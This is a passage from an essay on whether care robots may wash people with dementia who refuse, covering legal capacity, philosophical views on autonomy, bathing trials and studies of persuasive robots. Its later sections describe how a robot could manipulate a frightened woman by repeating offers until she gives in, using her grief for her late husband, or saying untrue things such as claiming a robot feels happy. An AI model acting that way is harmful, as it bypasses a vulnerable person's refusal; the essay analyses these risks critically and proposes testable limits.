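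A woman who has said for months that no stranger may see her naked could refuse a wash on this basis. A single push wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show her reason or whether she held the same view yesterday. The last condition also brings back part of the ordinary test. Someone who doesn't know that a dirty wound could make her seriously ill fails it, however strongly she objects.

### Capacity that comes and goes

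When a person's capacity fluctuates, the simplest response is to wait. Under the 2005 Act, anyone deciding in a person's best interests must consider whether she is likely to regain capacity and, if so, when. A robot's records of earlier washes might help the woman's carers find the time of day when she usually thinks most clearly.

Waiting works less well when the same decision recurs. In *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM* (2019), the Court of Protection, which handles such disputes in England and Wales, considered a woman whose ability to make decisions about her diabetes fluctuated. The judge treated managing the disease as one matter that included diet, blood tests, insulin and going to hospital when necessary, and found that she lacked capacity for it. Her carers therefore didn't need a new assessment before each meal or injection.

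Keeping a wound clean for weeks is like managing diabetes, because missing one wash may do little harm but missing several could lead to an infection. A hair wash is more like a single choice. If carers treated all personal care as one continuing decision, they could use a finding that a person can't make decisions about wound care to justify ignoring a lucid refusal of a hair wash. They should group decisions together only where the harm from separate refusals builds up.

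### A lifetime of cleanliness

Now suppose the woman lacks capacity and fights every wash, though she was scrupulously clean all her life. Her daughter says she would be mortified to see herself like this. The best-known philosophical dispute about dementia is over whether a person's earlier values or present wishes should count for more.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that we should respect even choices that are bad for the person making them because autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values and character. He rejects the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, since we also let people act against what they themselves believe is good for them, as many smokers do. Shaping a life requires a general ability to see particular choices as part of a whole life, which he says people with serious dementia have lost. He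 concludes that they have no right to have any decision respected purely for the sake of autonomy, even one they understand.

Dworkin also denies that someone who is occasionally lucid has this ability "periodically", because giving structure to a life takes time. His standard therefore differs considerably from the legal test, under which a woman may be able to decide whether to shower this morning no matter what other abilities she has lost.

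Dworkin argues that decisions people made while competent keep their authority. For example, a Jehovah's Witness might refuse blood transfusions in advance, then be left deranged by an accident and demand one. Dworkin thinks giving him the blood would violate his autonomy, because he is no longer competent to change his mind.

Dworkin's argument from autonomy would support the daughter washing her mother only if the mother had actually made a past decision about the circumstances she is now in. A letter asking her family to keep her clean even if she fought them would qualify. Dworkin explicitly excludes inferences from habits, so without such a letter, seventy years of daily baths would only be evidence about her best interests. He also accepts that opposing someone with dementia may upset her so much that it does more harm than good.

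Dworkin's 1993 book *Life's Dominion* offers the daughter a better argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains, he distinguishes interests in having pleasant experiences from "critical interests" in the things a person values for their own sake. A sailor may have a critical interest in his boat's survival, and it makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after he has died. By the same reasoning, being clean could still be good for the woman even though she no longer cares about it.

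The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In a 1986 article quoted in Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024), she argues that the interests of patients without capacity depend on their current physical and mental abilities, and that dignity and privacy can't affect the well-being of someone too impaired to appreciate them. On this view, if the woman no longer minds being dirty, her old standards are no reason to wash her. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser similarly argues that carers should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life.

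Dresser's view could also support overriding the woman's refusal. Her 1986 list of things that may no longer matter to such patients includes bodily integrity. If the woman can't appreciate bodily integrity either, the objection to holding her wrist depends on how much it frightens or hurts her, which carers have to weigh against the pain of an infected wound.

Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) challenges Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can no longer have critical interests or autonomy. She thinks the ability to value something is what matters, and many people keep this ability into the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease. As Bromwich and Millum summarise her view, someone who values a thing thinks she is right to want it, ties it to her sense of self-worth and cares about it for more than the experience it gives her. Such a person may need other people's help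 to act on what she values.

On Jaworska's view, the reason for the push is crucial. If the woman fights because the water is cold, she is expressing a desire, and warmer water may solve the problem. If she fights because she thinks a decent person doesn't undress in front of others, she is expressing a value, and her carers should help her live by it, perhaps by washing her under a towel. But someone with advanced dementia may be unable to explain why they are fighting, or may no longer hold values of this kind.

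Other philosophers set a lower threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seana Shiffrin thinks that controlling one's own experience by making choices deserves protection even when the choices don't express deeper values. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly defends some right to present autonomy because of the "sense of liberty" it provides. On both views, the person's push should be given some weight, whatever the reason for it.

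Franklin-Hall thinks the woman's past values and her present concerns both have some authority. A former value still counts, in his view, if dementia has removed her ability to understand it, because she never reconsidered it and changed her mind. To balance the two, he suggests imagining the woman as she was before her illness, watching her present self and knowing that she is about to take her place, and asking what she would want done.

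This approach is the most useful one for the daughter, partly because her mother's old values may conflict. A woman who bathed every day probably also wanted privacy when she did. If she could have seen two people holding her, naked and screaming, to wash her, she might well have preferred to stay dirty.

Under almost any of these views, the hair wash can wait, and Dworkin and Dresser could both support cleaning the wound because infection would harm her. They differ most over a case in between, such as a weekly bath that she doesn't need for her health but would once have thought essential.

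### Autonomy through other people

Relational theories of autonomy also connect the woman's past with her present. On these theories, people form and express their values through relationships, so someone who can no longer speak for herself may keep some autonomy through those who know her. Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, gives those people the tasks of finding out what she wants, acting on it, and taking responsibility for justifying the decision.

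Kropf thinks robots could help with the first two. A robot might learn that someone needs the toilet and either accompany them there or tell a nurse. He is less confident that a robot could justify a decision, since its explanation would only reflect its programming. He also limits his argument to early dementia, when people can still communicate fairly well. The robots he discusses are for conversation, reminders and company, and he considers them unsuitable for taking over personal hygiene. His paper therefore supports using a robot to find out why a woman with early dementia dislikes the shower, but offers little guidance on whether a robot should wash someone with advanced dementia who is pushing the robot away.

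Relational autonomy can also make it too easy to describe overruling someone as respecting her. Kropf suggests that a robot that stops a person from falling from a chair may strengthen her relational autonomy. The robot may well protect her, but if she wanted to get up, it has also stopped her from doing what she chose. Similarly, the daughter's knowledge of her mother is valuable evidence, but the daughter also wants the wash done. Her own wish isn't a sufficient reason for the wash, so she should be able to explain why her mother would have accepted it.

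### Automated judgements of capacity

A robot could in principle ask an AI model whether the woman has capacity. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test so far. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet the anonymised cases of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment. For each case, the models had to choose one of four legal grounds for restricting the person's capacity, or no guardianship. The researchers compared the answers with the recommendations of a board of three specialists, in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology.

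The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the board's recommendation in 86.3% of cases, but a program that always recommended full guardianship would have matched it in 65.8%. The board recommended full guardianship for 91% of people with dementia, so a model could do well on those cases from the diagnosis alone.

The models did much worse on borderline cases. Turkish law has a milder category for adults who ask for a guardian because of old age, disability or serious illness. The models identified only about 30% of the 27 people the board had placed in this category, and usually recommended full guardianship for the rest. This was partly because the case summaries didn't mention whether the person had asked for a guardian. Newer models may reason better about such cases, but they would still need that information.

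When Aydogan and colleagues repeated the test about a month later, each model gave the same answer as before in at least 94% of cases, which is reassuring only where the first answer was right.

The study is also a poor guide to decisions about washing. The models judged a person's overall legal status, but the nurse needs to know whether this woman can make one decision now. The models also worked from summaries that specialists wrote after doctors had examined the person, and a robot at the bedside would have no examination from that night.

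In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026), ten models read transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews and rated 100 symptoms and other features. The best two matched an expert panel on 72% of the ratings, more than most of the 108 early-career clinicians who watched the recordings. The clinicians tended to see symptoms that weren't there, while the models more often answered that they couldn't tell. That caution would be valuable in a care robot. But judging capacity is different from recognising symptoms, since a woman can be confused about the year and still know that she doesn't want a shower.

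### Predicting what she would have wanted

Another proposal is to predict the person's wishes. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes the original idea, a statistical model that would use surveys of many people to infer a patient's likely choice from characteristics such as age, education and religion. A newer version would use a language model trained on the patient's own emails, messages and other digital records.

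Supporters of software that predicts patients' preferences point to the weaknesses of the alternatives. Most people never write an advance directive, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes, and relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) acknowledges that research has yet to compare the software's accuracy with that of relatives, and cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

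Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised version is unnecessary if the patient's records contain relevant evidence, because her family can read it directly and in context. Without such evidence, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want. This argument slightly understates the software's usefulness, because it might find one important message among thousands, but the family should then read that message rather than rely on the prediction. The woman's old emails may show that she liked to be clean, but they are unlikely to mention being washed by a robot while she was frightened.

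Even a perfect prediction of what she would have wanted ten years ago wouldn't settle whether that wish should outweigh what she wants tonight. A robot that treated the prediction as her decision would be taking a side in the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser, even though no one had decided which side it should take.

### The cost of a wrong judgement

If someone wrongly concludes that the woman lacks capacity, people may handle her body against a decision she was entitled to make. The mistake can also be hard to correct, because carers may take her protests as further evidence of confusion. If someone wrongly concludes that she has capacity, they may leave her with a danger she doesn't understand, and how serious that is depends almost entirely on what she is refusing.

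A simple calculation shows how these costs interact. Let *p* be the probability that she has capacity, *W* the cost of overruling her if she does, *S* the harm from missing the wash, and *F* the fear and pain that force would cause her if she lacks capacity. Force has the lower expected cost only if

(1 − *p*)(*S* − *F*) > *pW*.

With invented scores of *S* = 1 and *F* = 5 for the hair wash, the left side cannot be positive, so force is wrong even if she certainly lacks capacity. If the scores for the wound are *S* = 30, *F* = 10 and *W* = 20, force has the lower expected harm when the chance that she has capacity is below 50%. If she is terrified and *F* rises to 25, that chance has to be below 20%.

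The robot therefore doesn't need a judgement of capacity to leave her hair alone. It would need one to decide about the wound, where there is little time to make it and both kinds of mistake are serious. An AI model's overall accuracy wouldn't give the robot *p* either, because a model that is right about most people may still be wrong about most borderline ones.

Clinicians often require more evidence of capacity when a refusal is riskier. This protects people from dangerous misunderstandings, but it also makes a refusal easiest to overrule when the person refusing has the most at stake.

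### What a robot may infer from a refusal

If no one has determined whether the woman has the capacity to make this decision, a robot may infer from her refusal that she doesn't want this contact now. It may also treat the refusal as a possible sign of pain, cold or fear. It shouldn't infer that she lacks capacity from the refusal, her diagnosis, or the daughter's remark that she "doesn't know what she's saying". It also shouldn't infer that she has understood and accepted the risk of an infection.

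These limits affect what the robot does after it stops. Since English law presumes capacity, the robot has no basis for treating her "no" as invalid. But it also can't assume she has made an informed choice to lie in faeces, so it should still call someone about the wound. It could ask one short question, such as "Does it hurt?", and pass on the answer.

An earlier assessment helps only if it covers the same decision. A note that a person can't manage her money is irrelevant to whether she can decide about washing. A recent finding that she can't make decisions about her wound care is relevant when she refuses that care, particularly if the nurse assessed her ability to make those decisions as a continuing matter, but it doesn't cover decisions about her hair. Even for the wound, the finding establishes only that someone else must decide in her best interests.

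## How often care can be given without force

Even if the woman can't make the decision and the wound needs cleaning, she may not have to be held down. She may be fighting cold water or a stranger's hands, and might accept the same care if it were given differently. The more often gentler methods work, the less often anyone has to choose between force and neglect. Almost all the evidence on how well these methods work comes from human carers, mostly in nursing homes.

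### What sets off resistance

In *Understanding and reducing refusals of personal care in dementia*, Backhouse groups the causes of refusal under the person's health, the surroundings, personal reasons and the carer's approach. The person may be in pain, depressed or hallucinating. The room may be cold, noisy or badly lit. She may be embarrassed, or convinced that she is already clean. The carer may be too abrupt, loud or quick. These causes need different remedies. Soft music, for example, will do little for someone who refuses care because her hip hurts.

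Washing combines many of them. *The bathing of older adults with dementia* (Rader, Barrick and colleagues, 2006) lists pain, fatigue, confusion and anxiety about being naked in front of strangers. *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention* (Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues) cites research finding that 20% to 40% of nursing-home residents with dementia hit, kick, scream or behave in similar ways during baths, and that many stay upset for hours. Washing the hair, armpits, groin or feet is especially likely to provoke this, so both of the woman's washes are difficult.

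The way carers speak also matters. "Elderspeak" is the cooing, over-familiar and repetitive speech that some people use with older people. *Strategies and interventions to reduce or manage refusals in personal care* (Backhouse, Dudzinski and colleagues) describes a trial with 27 residents in which staff learned to avoid it. Each percentage-point reduction in elderspeak was associated with a 0.43 percentage-point reduction in refusal. In another study, of eight residents, even positively worded instructions were associated with about double the odds of refusal. That study can't show which came first, since a carer may start giving instructions because the person is already pulling away.

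The most detailed survey of who refuses is *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2022). It covered 130 people with advanced dementia in England, each paired with a relative or care-home worker who regularly helped them. The carers reported which of 13 kinds of refusal, such as clamping the jaw or pushing the carer away, had happened in the past month. At least one had happened in 88 of the 129 pairs with data (68%). People who were more dependent in daily tasks or more agitated refused in more ways. The link with agitation is partly due to overlap between the measures, because the agitation scale also includes pushing and screaming.

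Backhouse and colleagues expected professionals and trained carers to meet fewer refusals, but found no reliable difference for either. In the raw figures, refusals were more common for both, occurring in 22 of the 24 care-home pairs compared with 66 of the 105 family pairs, and among 82% of trained carers compared with 59% of untrained ones. Training is unlikely to have caused refusals. Relatives may look for a course because they are already struggling, and people in care homes tend to be more dependent. The care-home group was also too small to rule out a real difference. Still, the survey gives reason not to assume that a dementia course will solve the problem. It did not measure pain, one of the more treatable causes of refusal.

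### Other ways to wash someone

The University of Iowa (2023) advises carers to ask what a bath is for, what kind would suit the person and how often they need one. This can remove the conflict altogether. If the aim is to stop a woman smelling of urine, she doesn't need a shower, and carers can wash her hair another time.

One alternative is the towel bath, which Bathing Without Battle's *Bathing Techniques* describes. The carer soaks a large, light towel and some smaller cloths in water at about 41 to 43°C, mixed with a no-rinse soap, and keeps them warm in a plastic bag. She uncovers the person's feet and lower legs and immediately covers them with the towel. She then unfolds it up the body as she draws back the bedclothes, so that little skin is exposed. She washes the person by massaging through the towel, starting wherever they mind least, and can offer them a cloth to wash their own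 face. She turns the person to wash their back with a second towel, then cleans the genital and rectal areas with a separate cloth.

Person-centred showering keeps the shower but changes the parts that upset people. Philip Sloane, a doctor who helped develop both methods, describes some of the changes in an article from AAPC, an American organisation for medical coders. His team padded the seats of shower chairs and found footstools for short residents. They taught carers to chat about things that interested the resident and to keep the spray off her face. For shampooing, a carer might lay a washcloth across the resident's forehead to keep water out of her eyes, or send her to a hairdresser.

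Other solutions were more personal. Miss Florence, whose family said she had refused showers and baths for ten years, let a nursing assistant wash her whole body while they sang "Jesus Loves Me" together. Mr Simmons could bear only short washes, so his family washed a seventh of his body each day. Mr Trask fought the staff of his care home until they asked his wife how she had washed him. She had always showered with him, and she came in to do so again. These cases come from the people who developed the training, who naturally chose ones that worked.

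Sometimes the carer can do less. Backhouse suggests asking whether the care has to happen today, then trying later, sending someone else or doing only the minimum. When a woman called Grace had been awake all night with what proved to be a urinary infection, her carer skipped the full bath, washed the most important areas under her dress and stopped when she became upset.

### The bathing trials

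Sloane and colleagues tested towel baths and person-centred showers in a randomised trial published in 2004. It took place in nine nursing facilities in Oregon and six in North Carolina, according to the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation. About 70 residents took part, all with severe cognitive impairment and a history of aggression or agitation during care. The researchers trained nursing assistants in one of the two methods, while a control group received usual care. They videotaped the baths and measured how often residents hit, grabbed or threatened people, how much of the time they yelled or cried, and how uncomfortable they seemed.

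Aggressive incidents fell by 53% with person-centred showering and 60% with the towel bath. In the control group they fell by 7%, which could have been chance. These figures compare each group with its own earlier behaviour. NICE's *Dementia* (2017), from the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, instead compares the trained groups with usual care:

| Difference from usual care | Person-centred shower | Towel bath |
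|---|---|---|
| Aggressive incidents per 15 minutes | 0.94 fewer (0.13 to 1.75 fewer) | 1.08 fewer (0.30 to 1.86 fewer) |
| Share of bath time with agitation or aggression | 8.9 points lower (23.4 lower to 5.6 higher) | 11.2 points lower (23.9 lower to 1.5 higher) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Both methods reduced aggressive incidents and discomfort, but the trial was too small to establish that residents were upset for less of the bath, or that they hit, bit and kicked less. NICE rated the evidence as low or moderate quality, depending on the measure.

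The headline percentages also don't show how many people could be washed without force. A 53% fall in incidents could mean that half the residents stopped fighting altogether, or that all of them fought half as often. The first would weaken the case for force far more than the second. The main measures also didn't cover what the carers did, so a resident might have stopped hitting because she gave up while someone held her arm, although the lower discomfort scores make this less likely.

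Gozalo and colleagues then tested the same training under ordinary conditions, in six New York nursing homes with 240 residents. A few staff from each home attended a two-day course and taught their colleagues. Bed baths rose from 11% to 28% of all baths, and the average bath shortened by a minute and a half, which weakens the objection that gentle care takes too long. But the effect on behaviour was much smaller than in the first trial. Among the 116 residents observed in all three rounds, the share of bath time with aggression or agitation fell from 21.2% to 17.3%. The fall in physical aggression, measured separately, could have been due to chance.

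The smaller effect may be due to the second-hand training. The New York study also included people with milder dementia and no history of fighting baths. Sloane co-wrote the study and co-runs a company that receives royalties connected with the training materials. But the observers didn't know which homes had received the training or what it involved.

The programme's developers claim more than these results support. Bathing Without Battle's *About Bathing* calls the battle over bathing "in most cases preventable". It cites ratings of more than 500 videotaped baths, in which aggression against carers fell by 56% and the share of time spent crying or screaming fell by 38%, so more than 60% of the crying and screaming remained.

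### Music, mouth care and care at home

Backhouse and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of ways to reduce refusals and concluded that some methods reduce them but none eliminates them. Only four of the 36 articles describing these studies earned a "strong" rating for quality. Konno and colleagues also called the evidence weak in an earlier review, from 2014.

Music is cheap and looks promising. In one study, carers sang to ten residents during morning care, and pulling away and grabbing at things decreased in most of them, though some still resisted. In a small randomised trial, 18 residents hit less when their favourite music was playing in the bath, but their physical resistance rose slightly, possibly by chance. Aromatherapy did not reduce refusals, and in one group they increased.

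A stronger trial tested a mouth-care programme with 100 people. Its carers tried to seem less threatening, using distraction or guiding the person's own hand. Refusals were as frequent as before, but people in the programme were more likely to agree to mouth care beforehand and to have it completed. This matters for the argument about force because a refusal need not be final. Someone may turn her head away twice and then open her mouth, so counting only refusals would miss some successful care.

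The main weakness of this research for the woman in the example is its setting. Twenty-eight of the 30 studies took place in long-term care facilities, and only one recruited people living at home. That study tested slow massage by family carers on nine people and found no significant reduction in refusals.

A Dutch programme called PRITAH (Prevention and Reduction of Involuntary Treatment at Home) may help to fill this gap. Ponstein and colleagues describe its four parts: the home-care organisation adopts a policy against involuntary treatment, case managers attend a kick-off meeting and three workshops, trained colleagues coach them at work, and everyone receives a list of alternatives. In an earlier study, staff became slightly more confident that they could avoid involuntary treatment, from 3.6 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, though this is only a step towards changing what happens to clients.

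The current trial compares case managers who receive the programme with others who don't, and measures involuntary treatment at the start and after 8 and 20 weeks. The team published its plan in October 2025 but has not yet published results. Even a large fall in involuntary treatment would need careful interpretation, because the districts are not randomly assigned and the case managers who attend the workshops also report on their own clients, so they may be reluctant to record failures. Forced hygiene is also only one of the 25 kinds of restraint and non-consensual care in the questionnaire, so the total could fall because families stop locking doors, while forced washing continues.

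### Why the wound is harder than the hair

No study gives the share of washes that carers could complete without force. Based on the bathing trials, they could probably avoid many struggles, but far from all. The methods are much more useful for some tasks than for others.

The daughter can use almost all of these alternatives for her mother's hair. She can wait for a good day, wipe the hair with damp cloths instead of pouring water over it, or ask a hairdresser to visit. If none of these works, the wash can wait.

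The most effective ways to avoid force may not be available for the wound. The nurse can't spread the cleaning over a week, wait for the woman to be in a better mood tomorrow, or start with the feet and leave the soiled skin for another day. She can still warm the room and the water, keep the woman covered, treat her pain beforehand, explain each step and let the woman's daughter hold a cloth with her. These measures might well be enough. If they aren't, the disagreement about force remains for the kind of care where stopping does the most harm.

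### Methods a robot could copy

None of these trials involved a washing robot, but a capable robot could plausibly follow some of the methods. It could keep the water at a steady temperature, play the right songs, wash one part of the body each day and speak in short, adult sentences. It could also hold out a cloth and let the woman wash her own face. McKnight's, a trade magazine for care providers, describes a Baltimore nursing home that asks new residents how, when and how often they used to bathe. The daughter could give a robot the same information.

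A robot might be better than a hurried carer at keeping to a patient's pace. In a qualitative study of 22 people included in the Backhouse review, patients cooperated when they and the nurse worked at the same pace, and refused when their paces differed. A robot with no other patients waiting could go slowly, provided its owner didn't set it a timetable. It would still have to detect the patient's pace, which is harder than always moving slowly.

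The towel bath would be difficult to automate. The cloth that protects the woman's modesty would also hide her skin from the robot's cameras, so the robot would have to feel through wet fabric whether it was pressing on a sore. It might make sense for the robot to prepare and warm the towels while a person does the washing.

Other methods depend on someone who knows the person. Miss Florence's carer waited until she seemed to be in a good mood, and Grace's carer stopped when she noticed that Grace was getting upset. A robot could learn the words of a hymn more easily than it could learn when to start singing. Mr Trask accepted the shower because his wife was in it. A robot could show a video of a relative asking the person to cooperate. This reduced refusals in a study of one resident, but it raises questions about persuasion as well as effectiveness.

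Familiarity alone isn't enough, since people in the English survey often refused their own relatives. A robot might spare the woman the embarrassment of undressing in front of a stranger, but it might also frighten her in a way a nurse would not. Researchers would have to test robots with people who resist care before assuming that the 53% or 60% reductions would also occur with a robot.

### Robots and restraint in Japanese nursing homes

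Some evidence links robots with less coercion, though it does not come from robots that wash people. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) surveyed Japanese nursing homes in 2020 and 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. Homes that adopted robots used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers. According to a summary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the link was strongest for monitoring robots, while robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls.

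The Robot Report's *Robots in nursing homes can improve patient care, employee retention, finds study* (2025) uses "robot" broadly, to cover machines for lifting and turning people, devices that residents use to move around and bathe, and monitoring systems such as bed sensors. A bed sensor that alerts staff when someone gets up could plausibly replace a bedrail, but not a hand holding someone's wrist during a wash, so a drop in recorded restraint is weak evidence about that kind of force.

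The study can't establish that robots caused the reduction in restraint. Better-run homes may both buy more robots and restrain fewer people. Homes that adopted robots also tended to employ more carers and keep them longer. Doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 3% more care staff, and the extra staff might explain the reduction.

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) has stronger causal evidence, but only for staffing. Japanese prefectures planned to subsidise different numbers of robots, for reasons that probably had little to do with any particular nursing home. Using those differences and 2017 data, the team found that robots made it easier for homes to keep staff. They leave the effects on residents to future research.

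Lee suggests that robots take over some of the physically demanding work and free carers for work that needs touch and empathy. If that is why the use of restraint fell, a robot might prevent more force by lifting, fetching and keeping watch than by washing people, because nurses would then have time to give towel baths themselves.

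## Whether persuasion, distraction or concealment is better than force

Carers can avoid force and still fail to respect the woman. Suppose her daughter falsely tells her that the doctor insists on a wash, or hides a sedative in her jam. Nobody has to hold the woman's wrists, but her daughter has still bypassed her refusal. Robots make this problem more pressing because they can already talk, show pictures and repeat an offer, while hardly any can wash a person.

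### Reasons, coaxing, distraction and tricks

In the hair wash example, a robot gives the woman a reason if it tells her something true that bears on her choice, such as that her scalp looks sore. It coaxes her if it adds a reward or emotional pressure, such as a biscuit afterwards or a remark that her daughter will be disappointed. It distracts her if it plays a film of her grandchildren so that she notices the sponge less. It tricks her if the method works only because she believes something false, such as that she has a wedding to get ready for. Most of these methods appear on Nordgren's scale.

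Some researchers class even the milder methods as restraint. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) reports that Norwegian researchers who studied nursing homes grouped distraction, persuasion, offers, white lies and threats together as "informal restraint". One of their examples was showing photographs to a resident who might otherwise have protested at being washed. Calling that restraint seems too harsh. The nursing assistant who sang hymns with Miss Florence also took her mind off the wash, and few people would say she was being restrained.

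A better test is whether the method would still work if the woman knew what the carer was doing. A nurse can say "Let's look at the photographs while I do your back" and the photographs will still hold the woman's attention, but the story about the wedding stops working once she learns there is no wedding.

The timing of a distraction also matters. Showing her the photographs before the wash may make it easier to bear, and she can still push the sponge away. Bringing them out after she has said no, so that the sponge can return while she is looking elsewhere, is close to a trick. Someone with advanced dementia may not understand an announcement, so the carer should also keep the sponge where she can see it and stop if she pulls back.

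### What happens when robots urge people to do things

Most of the evidence comes from people who were free to leave. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots that promote healthy behaviour. Of these, 22 were about exercise, nine about food or drink, two about medicines and two about hand sanitiser. The review lists none on bathing, partly because the team didn't search for it and excluded robots whose main job is physical assistance.

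*Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (Xu, van der Horst and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment showing that a robot's appeal can work but can also wear off quickly. In the experiment, 135 people, mostly in their twenties, sat and played a guessing game with Misty, a small robot with big eyes and a childlike voice that an experimenter secretly controlled. After about ten minutes, Misty asked each participant to stand up and walk around during a five-minute break. It told half of them that moving was good for their health, and the other half that it would make Misty happy.

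People who heard the emotional appeal stayed active for 207 seconds on average, compared with 164 seconds for those who heard the health advice. But the appeal did not make people reliably more likely to get up. Four of the 68 who heard it stayed seated, as did seven of the 67 who heard the health advice.

Sixty-six of the participants returned for a second session a week later. Five of them had stayed seated throughout the break in the first session, and 18 (27%) did so in the second. The team suggests that the novelty had worn off, or that people felt less need to be polite to a robot they had already met.

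The more effective appeal was also untrue, since a remotely controlled robot does not feel happiness. Yet participants rated it no more threatening to their freedom and no less appropriate than the health advice. People may not be good at noticing when a robot has influenced them. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a small study, one participant followed all three of the robot's suggestions but said it was not persuasive at all.

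Harsher tactics seem to work less well. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) describes two online experiments, with 61 and 93 people, about a robot that needs someone to make way so that it can clean. Of the 15 tactics, friendly and neutral ones were more acceptable and effective than negative ones, and threats and commands could provoke fear and resistance. The participants were safely at their computers, whereas a woman in bed has more reason to fear a commanding robot because she can't get away from it.

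*Using Robots at Home to Support Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* (Broadbent et al., 2018) reports a trial that randomly assigned 60 people leaving hospital with lung disease to have a robot at home for four months or to receive standard care. Those with the robot took 48.5% of their prescribed inhaler doses, compared with 29.5% in the other group, but had no fewer hospital admissions. The comparison group received no reminders, so the trial can't show that a robot works better than a phone alarm. It also doesn't distinguish patients who forgot a dose from those who decided against it.

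*Systematic Hydration Rounds Versus a Socially Assistive Robot to Promote Fluid Intake* (Vallès-Carvajal, Selva-Pareja and colleagues, 2026), the other study, found no benefit. It followed 57 residents of a Spanish nursing home for a month. On two floors, staff went round six times a day offering drinks and encouraging people to finish them. On the other two, staff still served the drinks, but a robot gave the reminders. Residents on the robot's floors drank about 354 ml a day less, after the team adjusted for their dependency and how much they drank beforehand. The study covered a single home. Staff recorded drinks on paper on some floors and on the robot's screen on others, which may explain part of the gap.

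When a resident answered the robot, it gave a standard reply encouraging her to drink, so someone who said "no, thank you" would presumably have heard more encouragement. Nobody knows how many refused, because the researchers did not measure whether people drank after each reminder.

These results suggest that a robot can, at least for a while, help people do something they already half intend to do. None of the experiments tested whether a robot could turn a refusal of intimate care into willing cooperation, which is much harder, so they give little reason to expect that one could persuade a frightened woman to be washed.

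### A persuader that never tires

A nurse who has heard "no" three times usually has to go and see someone else. A robot can stay and ask again. Suppose that each time it offers a wash, there is a one in ten chance that the woman says yes because she is tired or wants it to go away, even though she doesn't want the wash any more than before. If the offers are independent, the chance of at least one yes in *n* offers is

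1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is 27% after three offers, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. The one in ten is invented, and a real person might become angrier with each offer instead of more compliant. But the calculation shows why a yes to the twentieth offer is poor evidence of assent. The robot would probably have got one anyway.

Dementia could make this worse, because a woman who has forgotten the first nineteen offers can't complain about them, even though they may have left her irritable. People with better memories can object, as one man did in a University of New Hampshire pilot. Sanborn (2025), in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*, reports that he at first wanted a robot to remind him every day to wear suitable shoes for his walk, but later found it intrusive because he already knew what to do.

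Good carers persist after a refusal, and a robot that does the same can sometimes avoid force, because many refusals apply only to the moment. Garratt, Tolton and colleagues (2026), in *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*, interviewed 26 staff, residents and relatives in Australia. One worker thought a woman had refused her tablets because the worker was new to her. Another described a man who sometimes skipped the medicine that made him urinate when he was going out. A familiar carer might solve the first problem and a later dose the second. Asking again in the same voice ten minutes later would solve neither, so persistence is of little use unless something relevant to the person has changed.

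Another worry is that personalised appeals could be manipulative. Everyone in the small study of persuasive robots agreed that the robot would be more persuasive if it knew more about them. In *Somebody That I Used to Know*, Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021) point out that carers may imagine using robots to get people with dementia to eat or bathe when they don't want to, and that these people are already at high risk of manipulation.

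A robot can use what it learns about a woman to make her wash more pleasant or to pressure her into having it. If it knows that she likes warm water and Vera Lynn, it can provide both. If it learns that she gives in whenever it mentions her late husband, it can use her grief to make her agree. Software that counts only completed washes would treat both discoveries as equally useful. It might also choose the wrong time of day. Kubota and colleagues note that many people with dementia become more confused and anxious late in the day, so if she usually agreed at dusk, that might be because she was least able to object then.

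### Limits that someone could test

The simplest limit is a cap on repeated offers. A pause-and-escalate design could allow one repeat before a person takes over. The home robot for lung patients is a loose precedent. *Digital remote maintenance inhaler adherence interventions in COPD* reports that the system raised an alert when a patient missed three or more doses in a row, and a physiotherapist could then start a conversation. Those were missed doses rather than refusals, so the cap should be lower for a woman who has pushed the robot away.

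Nobody knows yet whether one repeat is the best limit. A trial could compare limits of one and three repeats, recording how many washes people accept, how distressed they become and how often they refuse the next day. The last measure matters because a robot could get someone to accept a wash today in a way that makes them more likely to refuse tomorrow.

The robot should also say nothing false to get a wash done. Lying would be a poor long-term method because, as Cox and colleagues observe, a lie may work less well each time, so the carer needs new ones, and it is unclear whether anyone should let a robot invent them. A rule against lying is easy to check by recording what the robot says about each wash and asking the nurse to mark anything untrue. The safest design would use a short list of approved sentences. The list would include "The doctor says you must" only if the doctor had said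 so, and it would leave out "It would make me happy".

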